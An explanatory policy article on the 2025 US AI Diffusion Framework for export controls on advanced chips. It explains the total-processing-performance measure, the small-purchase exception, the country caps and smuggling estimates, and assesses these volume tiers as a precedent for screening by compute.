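# Chip-quantity tiers in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework as a precedent for screening by compute volume

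## What was the AI Diffusion Framework, and how did it measure compute?

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, often called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US export regulation that required a government license for shipments of advanced AI chips to every country. It relaxed that requirement to varying degrees, depending on where the buyer was based and how much computing power the buyer wanted. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and required exporters to comply from 15 May 2025. BIS never enforced it. Commerce announced two days before the compliance date that it would not be enforced, and a later rule removed most of the Framework in November 2026.

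Earlier US chip controls depended on the chip's performance and who would receive it. In the preamble to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS explained those controls by the harm that even small numbers of advanced chips could do in the hands of certain foreign militaries and intelligence services. The Framework addressed a different concern, that clusters large enough to train the most advanced AI models would be built in countries under no embargo, where someone might steal, resell or misuse them. The size of a purchase therefore mattered, and BIS wrote that it would judge applications by the sensitivity of the destination, the quantity of computing power and the security measures the recipient accepted.

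### Licenses, exceptions and presumptions

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial goods, software and technology that may also have military uses. The authority for these rules comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. On the EAR's list of controlled items, entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers and circuit boards that contain them.

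When the EAR require a license to ship an item to a destination, an exporter has to apply to BIS and wait for approval, unless one of two alternatives applies. A license exception lets any exporter who meets its conditions ship without applying. Under validated end-user status, BIS vets a buyer in advance, and suppliers may then ship to it without individual licenses.

The EAR set the policy under which BIS reviews each license application. Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless it finds a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, BIS is expected to refuse, and the applicant has to persuade it otherwise. BIS can open or close a trade by changing the review policy alone. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review,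 though they still needed a license. The Framework also used a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial, for sales beyond certain limits.

The Framework's main change was to extend the license requirement for the top category of AI chips to the whole world. Previously, an exporter could send Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for AI training in 2023 and 2024, to a local company in Brazil or Singapore without a license. The new requirement also covered later reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country. Most advanced AI chips are made abroad, and the requirement applied to them through the foreign direct product rule, which puts foreign-made goods under US jurisdiction when their production depends on US technology.

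BIS gave practical reasons for requiring a license everywhere and then making exceptions. Chinese companies had reportedly bought chips through subsidiaries in countries that the earlier controls left out. A universal requirement would let BIS see where chips went and who used them, and attach conditions even to sales it expected to approve. The rule also put a new control on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models (the numbers a model learns in training, which its developer keeps private), but the volume tiers concern chips.

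### Three groups of countries

The license requirement was stricter for some countries than for others. Paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 of the EAR lists the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose these allies because their governments had measures to prevent technology diversion and because their firms were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared interests. Companies there could buy chips without a volume limit. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet published with the rule, summarized this as "No restrictions apply", which is a slight overstatement. The chips still shipped under a license exception,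 and the buyer had to sign a certification promising, among other things, not to pass them to companies from outside the group.

The most restricted destinations were Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its existing strict controls on these destinations, with a presumption of denial for the chips in question.

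Every country that was neither a listed ally nor in Country Group D:5 fell into a middle group, which included Poland, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates. The volume limits applied mainly to this group. Commentators often call the three groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, but these labels are easy to confuse with the tiers of purchase volume inside the middle group.

Under the EAR, a buyer's treatment depended on both its location and the country where it, or its ultimate parent, had its headquarters. BIS introduced this headquarters test for advanced chips in late 2023, so that a Chinese cloud company could not escape the controls by putting its data center in Malaysia. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's client alert *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed the test in guidance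 of 31 May 2026, after the rollback of the Framework had left the test's status in doubt.

The Framework added a headquarters test for allies as well. A buyer faced a presumption of denial if it was either located or headquartered in an arms-embargoed country. To use the chip exception for listed allies, a buyer needed both a site in one of those countries and a parent company based in one. The German subsidiary of an Indian company would have failed this test, even with its data center in Germany.

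### Total processing performance

To sort purchases by size, BIS needed a unit that would work across different chips. A plain count would treat an old chip and a new one as equal. The Framework instead used total processing performance (TPP), which BIS had already adopted to decide which individual chips to control. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had rewritten entry 3A090, whose technical notes contain the definition. For a single chip:

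TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle, so a chip's advertised speed depends on the format. Multiplying by the bit length largely cancels this out. An H100, in its faster SXM version, can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

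1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

On 16-bit numbers, the same chip runs at about half the speed, so the product of speed and bit length is the same. TPP is calculated from the speed on "dense" data, where the chip processes every number. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that the chip can skip a regular pattern of zeros, but TPP does not count that gain.

The cumulative TPP of a set of purchases is the sum of the individual values, according to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, the copy of the rule in AGORA, an online archive. A server with eight H100s comes to about 127,000 TPP. A buyer who takes 1,000 H100s and 1,000 weaker chips rated at 4,800 TPP each has bought about 20.6 million TPP. Dividing that total by the TPP of one H100 gives roughly 1,300 H100-equivalents, a more readable unit.

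The worldwide requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 whose performance was high for their physical size. Chips below these thresholds added nothing to a buyer's total, however many the buyer ordered. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming cards, could go to most of the world under a separate exception.

TPP is convenient because a seller can calculate it from a data sheet before anything ships. It is also crude, because it ignores memory and the links between chips, which have a large effect on how well a cluster trains AI models. BIS was aware of this, and it asked exporters to state memory bandwidth too in a separate part of the Framework, which covered notifications for less powerful chips bound for China and other embargoed countries. TPP is also a rate, so it measures how fast hardware could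 run but not how long the owner runs it. For AI models, the rule instead used the total number of operations used in training and set the threshold at 10^26. Running without a pause at their theoretical 8-bit speed, 1,700 H100s would need about eleven months to perform that many operations, and real training runs fall well short of theoretical speed.

### The tiers in outline

The Framework's limits, in TPP and in H100-equivalents, were these:

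| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents (rounded) | What the rule asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small purchases (License Exception LPP) | 26,900,000 per buyer per calendar year | 1,700 | No license; the buyer certifies that it is within the limit, and the seller sends BIS the certificate |
| Licensed sales to a middle-group country (the country allocation) | 790,000,000 per country for 2025–2027, all such sales together | 50,000 | A license, with a presumption of approval up to the limit and a policy of denial beyond it |
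| Licensed sales where the country's government has given security assurances | Up to 1,580,000,000 per country | 100,000 | A license on the same terms, after an arrangement between the two governments |
| National validated end user (NVEU) | 633,000,000 per company per country in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 | Advance approval of the company, security standards and regular reports |
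| Universal validated end user (UVEU), for companies based in listed allies | At most 25% of the company's total TPP outside the listed allies, and 7% in any one country there; US companies keep at least half in the United States | No fixed number | Advance approval of the company, security standards and regular reports |
| Buyers located and headquartered in listed allies | None | No limit | A signed certification, which goes to BIS for buyers whose purchases reach 253,000,000 TPP (about 16,000 H100s) |
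| Country Group D:5 and Macau | No volume allowance | None | A license, with a presumption of denial |

Most people saw these limits as numbers of chips. The White House fact sheet listed "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs" for small orders, 50,000 for a country and 320,000 for a national validated end user. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the type of chip that does most AI work.) The fact sheet did not specify the GPU model, but dividing the rule's TPP figures by those counts gives between 15,800 and 15,825 TPP per chip each time, so the "advanced GPU" was effectively an H100.

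News reports presented the converted GPU counts as the rule itself. Defense One (2025) reported that organizations outside the trusted programs could buy no more than 50,000 GPUs per country. Readers might take this as a limit for each organization, but the rule set one total for all licensed sales to a country. The number of GPUs allowed also depended on the chip. A country could have imported about 25,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100, or about 165,000 chips at the 4,800 TPP floor. The fact sheet implied this when it described the doubled country limit as 100,000 of "today's advanced GPUs".

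### Dates, and what an unenforced rule can show

BIS issued the Framework as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency invites public comment. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, the same day as BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published the text two days later. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and some security requirements for data centers were not due until January 2026. In the meantime, companies that could move quickly were allowed to use the new exceptions and authorizations, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

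In an announcement on 13 May 2025, Commerce stopped enforcing the Framework but did not repeal it. A year later, GAO concluded that the Framework remained legally in effect, even though the rights and duties it created no longer functioned in practice. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it, citing the five-year limitation period for export violations. Some companies may therefore have adjusted their behavior to an unenforced rule, though how many is unknown. The uncertainty lasted until 19 November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded most of the text (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

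Despite this history, the Framework can still serve as a precedent for design. Its drafters had to decide whose purchases to add together, which chips to count, over what period, and who should vouch for the total. Anyone who wants to screen customers by compute volume faces the same decisions, and can see in the Framework how the drafters settled them in finished legal language. The Framework also provides useful political evidence, because companies and foreign governments were reacting to exact numbers that they expected to have to follow.

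The framework provides almost no evidence of how such tiers perform. No one learned whether buyers would have split their orders to stay below a limit, whether BIS would have caught false certifications, or how long licenses would have taken. BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its allocation each country had used, but the last update is dated 15 January 2025, the day the rule was published.

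## How did the exception for small chip purchases work?

The Framework's License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP) let sellers ship up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips, about 1,700 H100s, to one buyer in a calendar year without applying to BIS for a license. These chips did not count toward the limit for the buyer's country, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, a compliance guide from a Washington think tank. The exception's name is a little misleading because it covered the most powerful chips on the market and limited only the quantity.

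### Eligible chips and destinations

BIS's *Part 740* sets out the conditions in section 740.29 of the EAR. The exception covered chips in 3A090.a, the top category of control, the computers and circuit boards that contain them, and some equipment from other entries that reaches the same performance. It did not cover software or technical information. The buyer could be anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5, but the headquarters test excluded Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The German subsidiary of an Indian company could use this exception, although it could not use the one for listed allies.

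The regulations contradicted each other for some countries. Section 740.2 lists the few license exceptions that sellers may use to send advanced chips to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. When BIS revised this list as part of the Framework, it added the other two new exceptions, one of them only for model weights, but not LPP. On a literal reading, even a small purchase in those countries still needed a license, although section 740.29, which sets out LPP, excluded only Macau and Country Group D:5. The regulations give no reason for the omission, and the wording was unchanged in December 2025.

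The omission also made the exception nearly useless in its first months. Sellers could use LPP immediately, but no one had to comply with the worldwide license requirement until 15 May 2025. Before then, most eligible buyers who needed a license were in the countries where section 740.2 seems to have ruled LPP out.

### How purchases added up

The yearly limit applied to each "ultimate consignee". In export law this usually means the party abroad that finally receives the goods, but for this exception BIS defined it as the ultimate parent company that owns the chips, so a group with subsidiaries in Chile and Kenya had one allowance for both.

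A buyer's purchases from all sellers counted toward the same total. AGORA's copy of the rule shows that BIS set no limit on the number of shipments or sellers, as long as the total stayed below 26,900,000 TPP. Sending the chips through intermediaries, such as freight forwarders, did not give the buyer a new allowance.

When a company headquartered in a listed ally owned chips that another organization would operate, it could count them against the operator's limit instead of its own. For example, if a Japanese company placed 1,000 H100s with a Brazilian data center operator and another 1,000 with a Kenyan one, it could count each batch against that operator's limit and would need no license. An Indian company doing the same thing would have to count all 2,000 against its own limit and would need a license for about 300 of them. The regulation did not explain how the owner should document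 its choice, and the standard certificate had no place for it.

### What the buyer certified and the seller reported

Before shipping anything, the seller had to obtain a signed certificate from the buyer. In it, the buyer:

- acknowledged that the chips were coming under LPP;
- agreed not to pass them to any user, or put them to any use, that part 744 of the EAR prohibits (this part covers weapons programs and blacklisted companies, among others);
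- certified that it had not already received 26,900,000 TPP under the exception in that calendar year.

The seller then had to email a copy of the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the shipment. Larger shipments also required advance notice, with the threshold set at 3,200,000 TPP, or about 202 H100s. The buyer also had to tell BIS when it received the shipment that used up its allowance.

The certificate had two weaknesses. Buyers had to confirm that they had not yet reached the yearly limit, but not that the new order would keep them within it. A company that had already received 1,600 H100s could have signed truthfully and ordered 500 more, and nothing on the certificate would have shown that the sale broke the limit. The certificate also asked for the type of item and its classification, but not the quantity.

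Only BIS would have heard from every seller. A buyer could have ordered 200 H100s from each of nine sellers, about 100 chips over the limit in total, without triggering any advance notice. BIS would have received nine certificates with no quantities on them. It could have asked the sellers for their records or checked US export filings, which must include a code for the license exception. But those filings cover goods leaving the United States, and many AI servers ship from factories in Asia.

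### Why local resale was excluded

LPP covered exports and reexports but not in-country transfers, which are changes in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. Under section 740.1, an exception that authorizes reexports normally also authorizes in-country transfers on the same terms, so BIS had to exclude them explicitly.

Section 740.29 does not explain why. The most likely reason is that local resale would have let companies exceed their limits. A Brazilian company with an unused allowance could have imported 1,700 H100s and sold them to another company in Brazil that had already reached its limit. The buyer would then have gained chips without another shipment across a border.

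Sellers could not use the exception for sales through distributors, according to two legal summaries, Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) and the law firm Wiley's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*. Section 740.29 does not mention distributors, but it requires the chips to go "directly" to the buyer. A freight forwarder could therefore handle them on the way, but a wholesaler could not buy them for stock and find customers later. This would have inconvenienced many of the small buyers that the exception served. For example, a university that normally orders its servers from a local dealer would have had to import them itself or wait for a license.

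### Three buyers

Suppose a Brazilian university orders 200 H100s from a US server maker. The chips total 3,166,400 TPP, about 12% of the university's allowance and just below the level that requires advance notice. The server maker collects the certificate, ships the servers and emails the certificate to BIS, but no official reviews the sale.

Suppose a Polish startup buys 1,500 H100s, 900 from one seller and 600 from another. Its purchases total 23,748,000 TPP, which leaves room for 199 more H100s that year. If each order is sent in a single shipment, both sellers have to notify BIS in advance, but neither can see the other's sale. If the startup then orders 300 from a third seller, it will exceed the limit by about 100 chips. The third seller will find out only if the startup discloses its earlier purchases or BIS connects the sales.

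A third company buys about 1,700 H100s every January, starting in 2025. (The exact limit is 1,699, because 1,700 come to 26,914,400 TPP.) It owns about 3,400 after its second purchase and about 5,100 after its third, in January 2027. It has never exceeded its allowance or needed a license.

LPP limited the number of chips a buyer could receive in a year, regardless of how many it already owned. A company with 20,000 H100s got the same allowance as one with none. Chips received under a license did not count against the allowance either. BIS defined the country allocation, by contrast, as a cumulative total from 2025 onward.

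The total stock of chips matters more for training AI models than the number bought in a year. At theoretical speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about eleven months on 1,700 H100s but less than four months on 5,100. A yearly limit restrains the stock in the long run, since old chips fail or become uneconomic. If the company retired its chips after five years, its stock would level off at about 8,500, which is still five times the number that BIS let a buyer acquire in a year without review.

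Counting by calendar year loosened the limit further. A buyer could use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January, and have 3,400 H100s within a few weeks. A limit on any twelve consecutive months would have prevented this, though sellers and BIS would have found it harder to track.

### What the exception depended on

Because BIS did not review these purchases in advance, the limit depended on buyers being who they claimed to be and certifying their purchases truthfully, and on sellers keeping proper records. Sellers had some reason to be careful, because under section 740.1 anyone who uses a license exception certifies that the sale meets all of the exception's conditions. BIS can also suspend an exception without notice, stop a shipment or order goods in transit to be returned, but it first has to know that something is wrong.

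The main worry was that one buyer could appear as several. BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, which covered subsidiaries that a company openly owned but not those whose ownership was hidden. A buyer using ten companies with different owners on paper could have imported about 17,000 H100s in a year, and each company would have submitted a certificate that looked correct.

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes two main routes that smugglers were already using to get chips to China. On one, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers in third countries and reexport them. On the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy larger quantities directly from server makers or chip companies, and send some of the chips on. A license-free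 allowance could have made only the shell-company route easier. The bar on sales through distributors would have hindered that route if sellers could tell distributors from genuine users.

### The dispute over the level

In February 2025, Fortune's *Trump seeks to toughen Biden chip controls* (2025) reported that some officials in the new Trump administration wanted to lower the limit so that more sales would require a license. The AI developer Anthropic, which supported the Framework, also asked for a lower limit in March, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

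Anthropic repeated the request in its submission to Commerce, *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), dated 29 April. It valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million and argued that unreviewed orders of this size were a smuggling risk. It accepted that the allowance served legitimate businesses. It wanted the End-User Review Committee, a body of several government agencies, to weigh smuggling against the needs of trade and choose a number, and did not propose one itself.

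The next day, in *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic described the danger as people making multiple purchases just under the limit. This overlooks that BIS would have counted all of a buyer's purchases in a year toward the same total, so repeated orders would have worked only with false certificates or with several companies posing as separate buyers. The risk was still real because it is hard to establish who a buyer is. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since it competes with Chinese AI developers that need these chips.

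In the same month, Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters, in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, that officials were considering a cutoff of 500 H100s, according to a single source. That many chips would total about 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of the original allowance, and cost about $12 million at Anthropic's price. Commerce never adopted the cutoff, because in May it stopped enforcing the whole Framework.

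The case for the higher limit was that small buyers pose little risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* described LPP as covering amounts of computing power that "do not present significant national security risks". Wiley used the same words, so both firms were probably repeating BIS's own explanation. The Framework was aimed mainly at very large clusters, and 1,700 H100s are not enough to build one. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reported that Nvidia, which designs the H100, publicly criticized Anthropic's position.

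A lower limit would also have given BIS more license applications to process. CNAS considered BIS under-resourced, with a budget of $191 million and enforcement funding that had fallen in real terms. Staff reviewing small orders, such as a hospital's order for 600 chips, would have had less time to investigate shell companies.

Still, the argument that small purchases pose little risk holds only if the buyer keeps the chips. A university with 1,500 H100s may be no threat, but a shell company can order the same number and pass them on to a much larger cluster in China. How much this matters depends partly on how much smuggling there is and whether it happens in small lots.

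### How many chips smugglers have moved to China

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, published the fullest recent estimate of chip smuggling to China in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be roughly a third of China's total AI computing power.

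Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. First, it gathered allegations of diverted or missing chips from indictments and news investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this figure to allow for false or exaggerated claims, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Second, it estimated sales on the gray market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. It multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year (about 200 to 12,000 in most periods), then added a share for chips that bypass these sellers. It ran both calculations many times with randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo simulation). The median was about 530,000 for the allegations and about 700,000 for the gray market. Epoch AI combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on allegations.

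The range is wide mainly because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that between 10% and 80% of it had been detected, with a median of 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Epoch AI did not count Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries, which was generally legal.

Two earlier estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. CNAS put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three into H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges:

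| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The estimates are not independent, so their agreement is only limited evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modeled the gray market largely on CNAS's method. Trade statistics offer a separate check. In September 2026, an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Such gaps can have innocent causes, but this one is consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled from Malaysia to China.

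These figures come from a period when BIS enforced no worldwide license requirement, so they show how strong demand was. They don't measure smuggling through LPP or show how well a volume limit would have restrained that demand.

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions. The quantities in both would have needed a license even without a cut in the limit from 1,700 to 500, unless the buyers had split them among many companies. In one case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, apparently imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could locate at its sites.

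Only one of the smaller cases falls between the two limits, at about 1,600 H100s. Several others are a little above 1,700, including one of 1,776 and one of about 2,000. These are totals for whole schemes, and an order within a scheme can be much smaller. Epoch AI cites a Chinese vendor who told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. A buyer placing one such order a year would have been exempt even with a limit of 500.

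A lower limit would have made splitting harder, because smugglers would have had to invent more buyers. To bring in the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates for 2025, they would have needed about 280 companies, each using its full allowance of 1,700. With an allowance of 500, they would have needed 960, and each additional company would have given a seller or BIS another chance to notice something wrong.

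## How did the country caps work?

A seller needed a license from BIS to supply a buyer in the middle group that lacked validated status and wanted more chips than the small-purchase exception allowed. BIS would presume approval until it had licensed 790,000,000 TPP, about 50,000 H100s, to the buyer's country for 2025 to 2027. This limit was the country allocation, often called the country cap. Once a country reached it, BIS's policy was to refuse further applications, even for buyers it had no reason to distrust.

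### What an application had to contain

The filing rules in AGORA's copy of the Framework required the seller to apply separately for each country, state the total TPP of each item, and attach a purchase order or an equivalent contract. The order could be conditional on BIS granting the license, but it had to be for an actual sale. BIS would generally license no more chips than the order listed. It planned to make most of these licenses valid for one year, and the seller had to ship the chips within that time.

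BIS wanted the purchase orders partly to track how much of each country's allocation remained. The orders also made it harder for a company to tie up its country's allocation by applying for far more chips than it meant to buy.

BIS estimated that the whole Framework would add 800 submissions, including license applications and other filings. It apparently expected most sales to go ahead under exceptions or validated status.

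### The license review policy

Section 742.6(b)(10) of the EAR told BIS how to review these applications. Its clauses on advanced AI chips were:

| Clause | Buyers | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| (iii)(A)(1) | Located or headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5 | Presumption of denial |
| (iii)(A)(2) | Located or headquartered in a listed ally | Presumption of approval |
| (iii)(B)(1) | Located or headquartered in any other country, while its allocation lasts | Presumption of approval |
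| (iii)(B)(2) | The same buyers, after the allocation runs out | Policy of denial |
| (iii)(C) | In countries whose governments have given the United States security assurances | As in (B), with an allocation up to twice as large |

Quantity made no difference for embargoed countries. Under a separate paragraph, BIS presumed approval for the less powerful chips in entry 3A090.b outside Macau and Country Group D:5, with no volume limit.

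In the preamble, BIS promised to weigh the destination, the amount of computing power and the recipient's security measures. But under the review policy for the middle group, its decisions depended directly on only where the buyer was located or headquartered and how much computing power BIS had already licensed to that country. Security measures mattered indirectly, because a government could offer assurances and a company could seek validated status.

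The size of an individual order did not affect the presumption. If the allocation had room for either, an application for 2,000 H100s and one for 40,000 would have received the same presumption, and a single buyer could have taken a country's whole allocation. BIS could still have refused a buyer it considered risky, or attached conditions to the license. But the policy did not require it to examine larger orders more closely, though one might expect that of a rule that tiers purchases by volume.

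Once a country's allocation ran out, the "policy of denial" gave applicants almost no opportunity to argue for a license. *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, called this a presumption of denial, but that is the milder standard that BIS applied to embargoed countries. Read literally, the Framework treated a Polish university applying after Poland's allocation had run out more strictly than a company in China, though in practice both would have expected a refusal.

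Clauses (A)(2) and (B) overlapped. Suppose a US cloud company without validated status wanted to build a data center in Brazil. Clause (A)(2) gave it a presumption of approval because it was headquartered in a listed country, but clause (B) also covered it because the chips were going to Brazil. ArentFox Schiff read the policy as giving any recipient with a parent company in a listed country a presumption of approval. If that reading was right, the company could have kept buying after Brazil's allocation ran out. Its earlier purchases would still have counted against the allocation, since BIS counted everything it licensed to a destination. That would have left less for Brazilian firms, which were bound by the limit.

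### What counted toward the allocation

The regulation described the allocation as a limit on a country's "cumulative installed base", meaning all the chips in place there. BIS did not plan to measure this. It would add up the TPP it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025, which left out chips that arrived in other ways:

- Chips exported before 2025 did not count.
- Purchases under LPP did not count. The regulation implies this, because these purchases needed no license, and BIS confirmed it in its press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025).
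- Chips for validated data centers did not count, because those companies had separate limits.
- Chips that manufacturers held for development, production or storage did not count if they came in under License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which BIS created to protect supply chains.

Chips imported under the LPP allowance didn't count against a country's allocation, so 30 unrelated companies that each used their full allowance could have imported more than 50,000 H100s in a year without reducing it. Summaries of the rule sometimes omitted this. For example, the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* described the allocation as covering all advanced chips exported to a country.

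BIS gave inconsistent dates for the start of the count. The first version of its dashboard page, dated 15 January 2025, listed 1 January. By 10 February, BIS had changed this to 13 January, which was the date in the preamble and the day the rule took effect. The difference would have affected few countries, because in early January only some of the middle group, such as the United Arab Emirates, needed licenses for these chips.

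The compliance date mattered more, because sellers could still ship to countries such as Brazil without a license until 15 May 2025. If BIS had followed the regulation and counted only the chips it licensed, those chips would not have counted toward the cap either. A Brazilian company that ordered early could therefore have bought any quantity without reducing what was left for others.

The preamble and the regulation also differed on the period each cap covered. One sentence of the preamble describes BIS totaling the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", which suggests an allowance that restarted each January. Under the regulation, and elsewhere in the preamble, BIS counts cumulatively from 2025. A yearly allowance would have permitted about 150,000 H100s per country from 2025 through 2027, instead of 50,000. BIS planned to review the allocations every year with the Departments of State,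 Energy and Defense, but it set no figure for the years after 2027.

According to the preamble, chips would stop counting toward a country's cap if they failed or were lost, damaged, relocated or resold. BIS could have applied this rule only if someone told it what had happened to the chips. Validated data centers had to report such losses twice a year, but the review policy set no similar duty for companies that bought under a license, though BIS could have written one into each license. The policy also left open whether chips that BIS had licensed but the seller never shipped would return to the allocation when the license expired.

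Companies could check the public dashboard before signing a contract to see how much of a country's allocation was left, but it did not list applications still under review. A company could see that 10,000 H100s were available, order that many, and then find that BIS had given the remaining allocation to another applicant.

### Three firms and one allocation

Suppose three Brazilian firms apply in turn for 20,000, 25,000 and 15,000 H100s, and BIS has not yet licensed any chips to Brazil. At 15,832 TPP per chip, the count runs as follows:

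| Applicant | H100s | TPP of the order | Brazil's total with the order | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First firm | 20,000 | 316,640,000 | 316,640,000 | Presumption of approval |
| Second firm | 25,000 | 395,800,000 | 712,440,000 | Presumption of approval |
| Third firm | 15,000 | 237,480,000 | 949,920,000 | Policy of denial |

After the first two licenses, Brazil has 77,560,000 TPP left, enough for 4,898 H100s. The third order, for 15,000 chips, would take the country about 160 million TPP over its limit, so BIS refuses it, even though it is the smallest of the three. Any two of the orders would fit within the allocation, so BIS would refuse whichever came last.

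The treatment of the third order is less certain than the table suggests. BIS was to presume approval "up to" the allocation and deny applications after the country had met it. Brazil has not yet met its allocation when the third firm applies, and the regulation does not specify how to treat an order that would exceed it. BIS might have licensed 4,898 chips and refused the rest, or the firm could have reapplied with a smaller purchase order.

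The third firm could also have bought 1,699 H100s each calendar year under LPP. With the 4,898 licensed chips, it would have had 9,995 by 2027, about two-thirds of what it wanted.

The firm's prospects also depended on what the other two did. BIS gave the example on its dashboard page of a "company ABC" whose licensed chips count against the host country's allocation until the company becomes a national validated end user and receives its own allocation. If the second Brazilian firm had obtained that status before ordering, its 25,000 chips would not have counted against Brazil's allocation, and the first and third firms would have needed only 35,000 between them. BIS did not make clear whether chips a company had already bought under a license would also stop counting once it gained that status.

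### How a government could raise the limit

A country's allocation could rise by up to 100%, to 1,580,000,000 TPP, if its government gave the United States assurances about security. BIS would then add the country to paragraph (b) of supplement no. 5 to part 740. In the example, an increase of just over 20% would have been enough for all three Brazilian firms.

The regulation did not specify what a government had to promise. The preamble refers only to a commitment to protect advanced chips in line with US national security interests. According to a summary of the rule by TecEx, a company that handles technology imports, governments would sign arrangements on shared values in AI and align their efforts on export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

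Unlike export controls and technology security, clean energy has no direct bearing on whether chips might leak to China, so the Biden administration may have seen larger allocations partly as a bargaining tool in wider negotiations. Because the terms were so open, US officials could have asked different things of different countries. They could also have granted increases smaller than the 100% maximum.

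The State and Commerce Departments would lead the negotiations, but a company could prompt them to start. If a seller wanted to exceed a country's allocation, BIS asked it to say so in its license application and to name the foreign officials the US government should contact. A buyer that was refused chips therefore had a reason to lobby its own government, although any increase would also have benefited its competitors.

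No country is known to have completed the process. The list of countries with larger allocations was empty when BIS published the rule, and it was still empty in a copy of the regulation checked on 28 July 2025 (CustomsMobile, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740*, 2025). Commerce had stopped enforcing the Framework by then.

### Shared and individual limits

All licensed buyers in a country would have drawn on the same country allocation, measured in TPP. The LPP limit, also measured in TPP, applied to each company separately, so one company's purchases would not have reduced another's allowance.

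A buyer can work out its position under an individual limit from its own records, but its treatment under a shared limit depends on what others have bought. BIS would have refused the third Brazilian firm's order without finding anything suspicious about the firm, and might have approved the same order a month earlier. Other suppliers and regulators would have learned nothing from the refusal about the firm's risk. A shared limit can restrain how much computing power builds up in one place, but it is a poor way to decide which customers to examine more closely.

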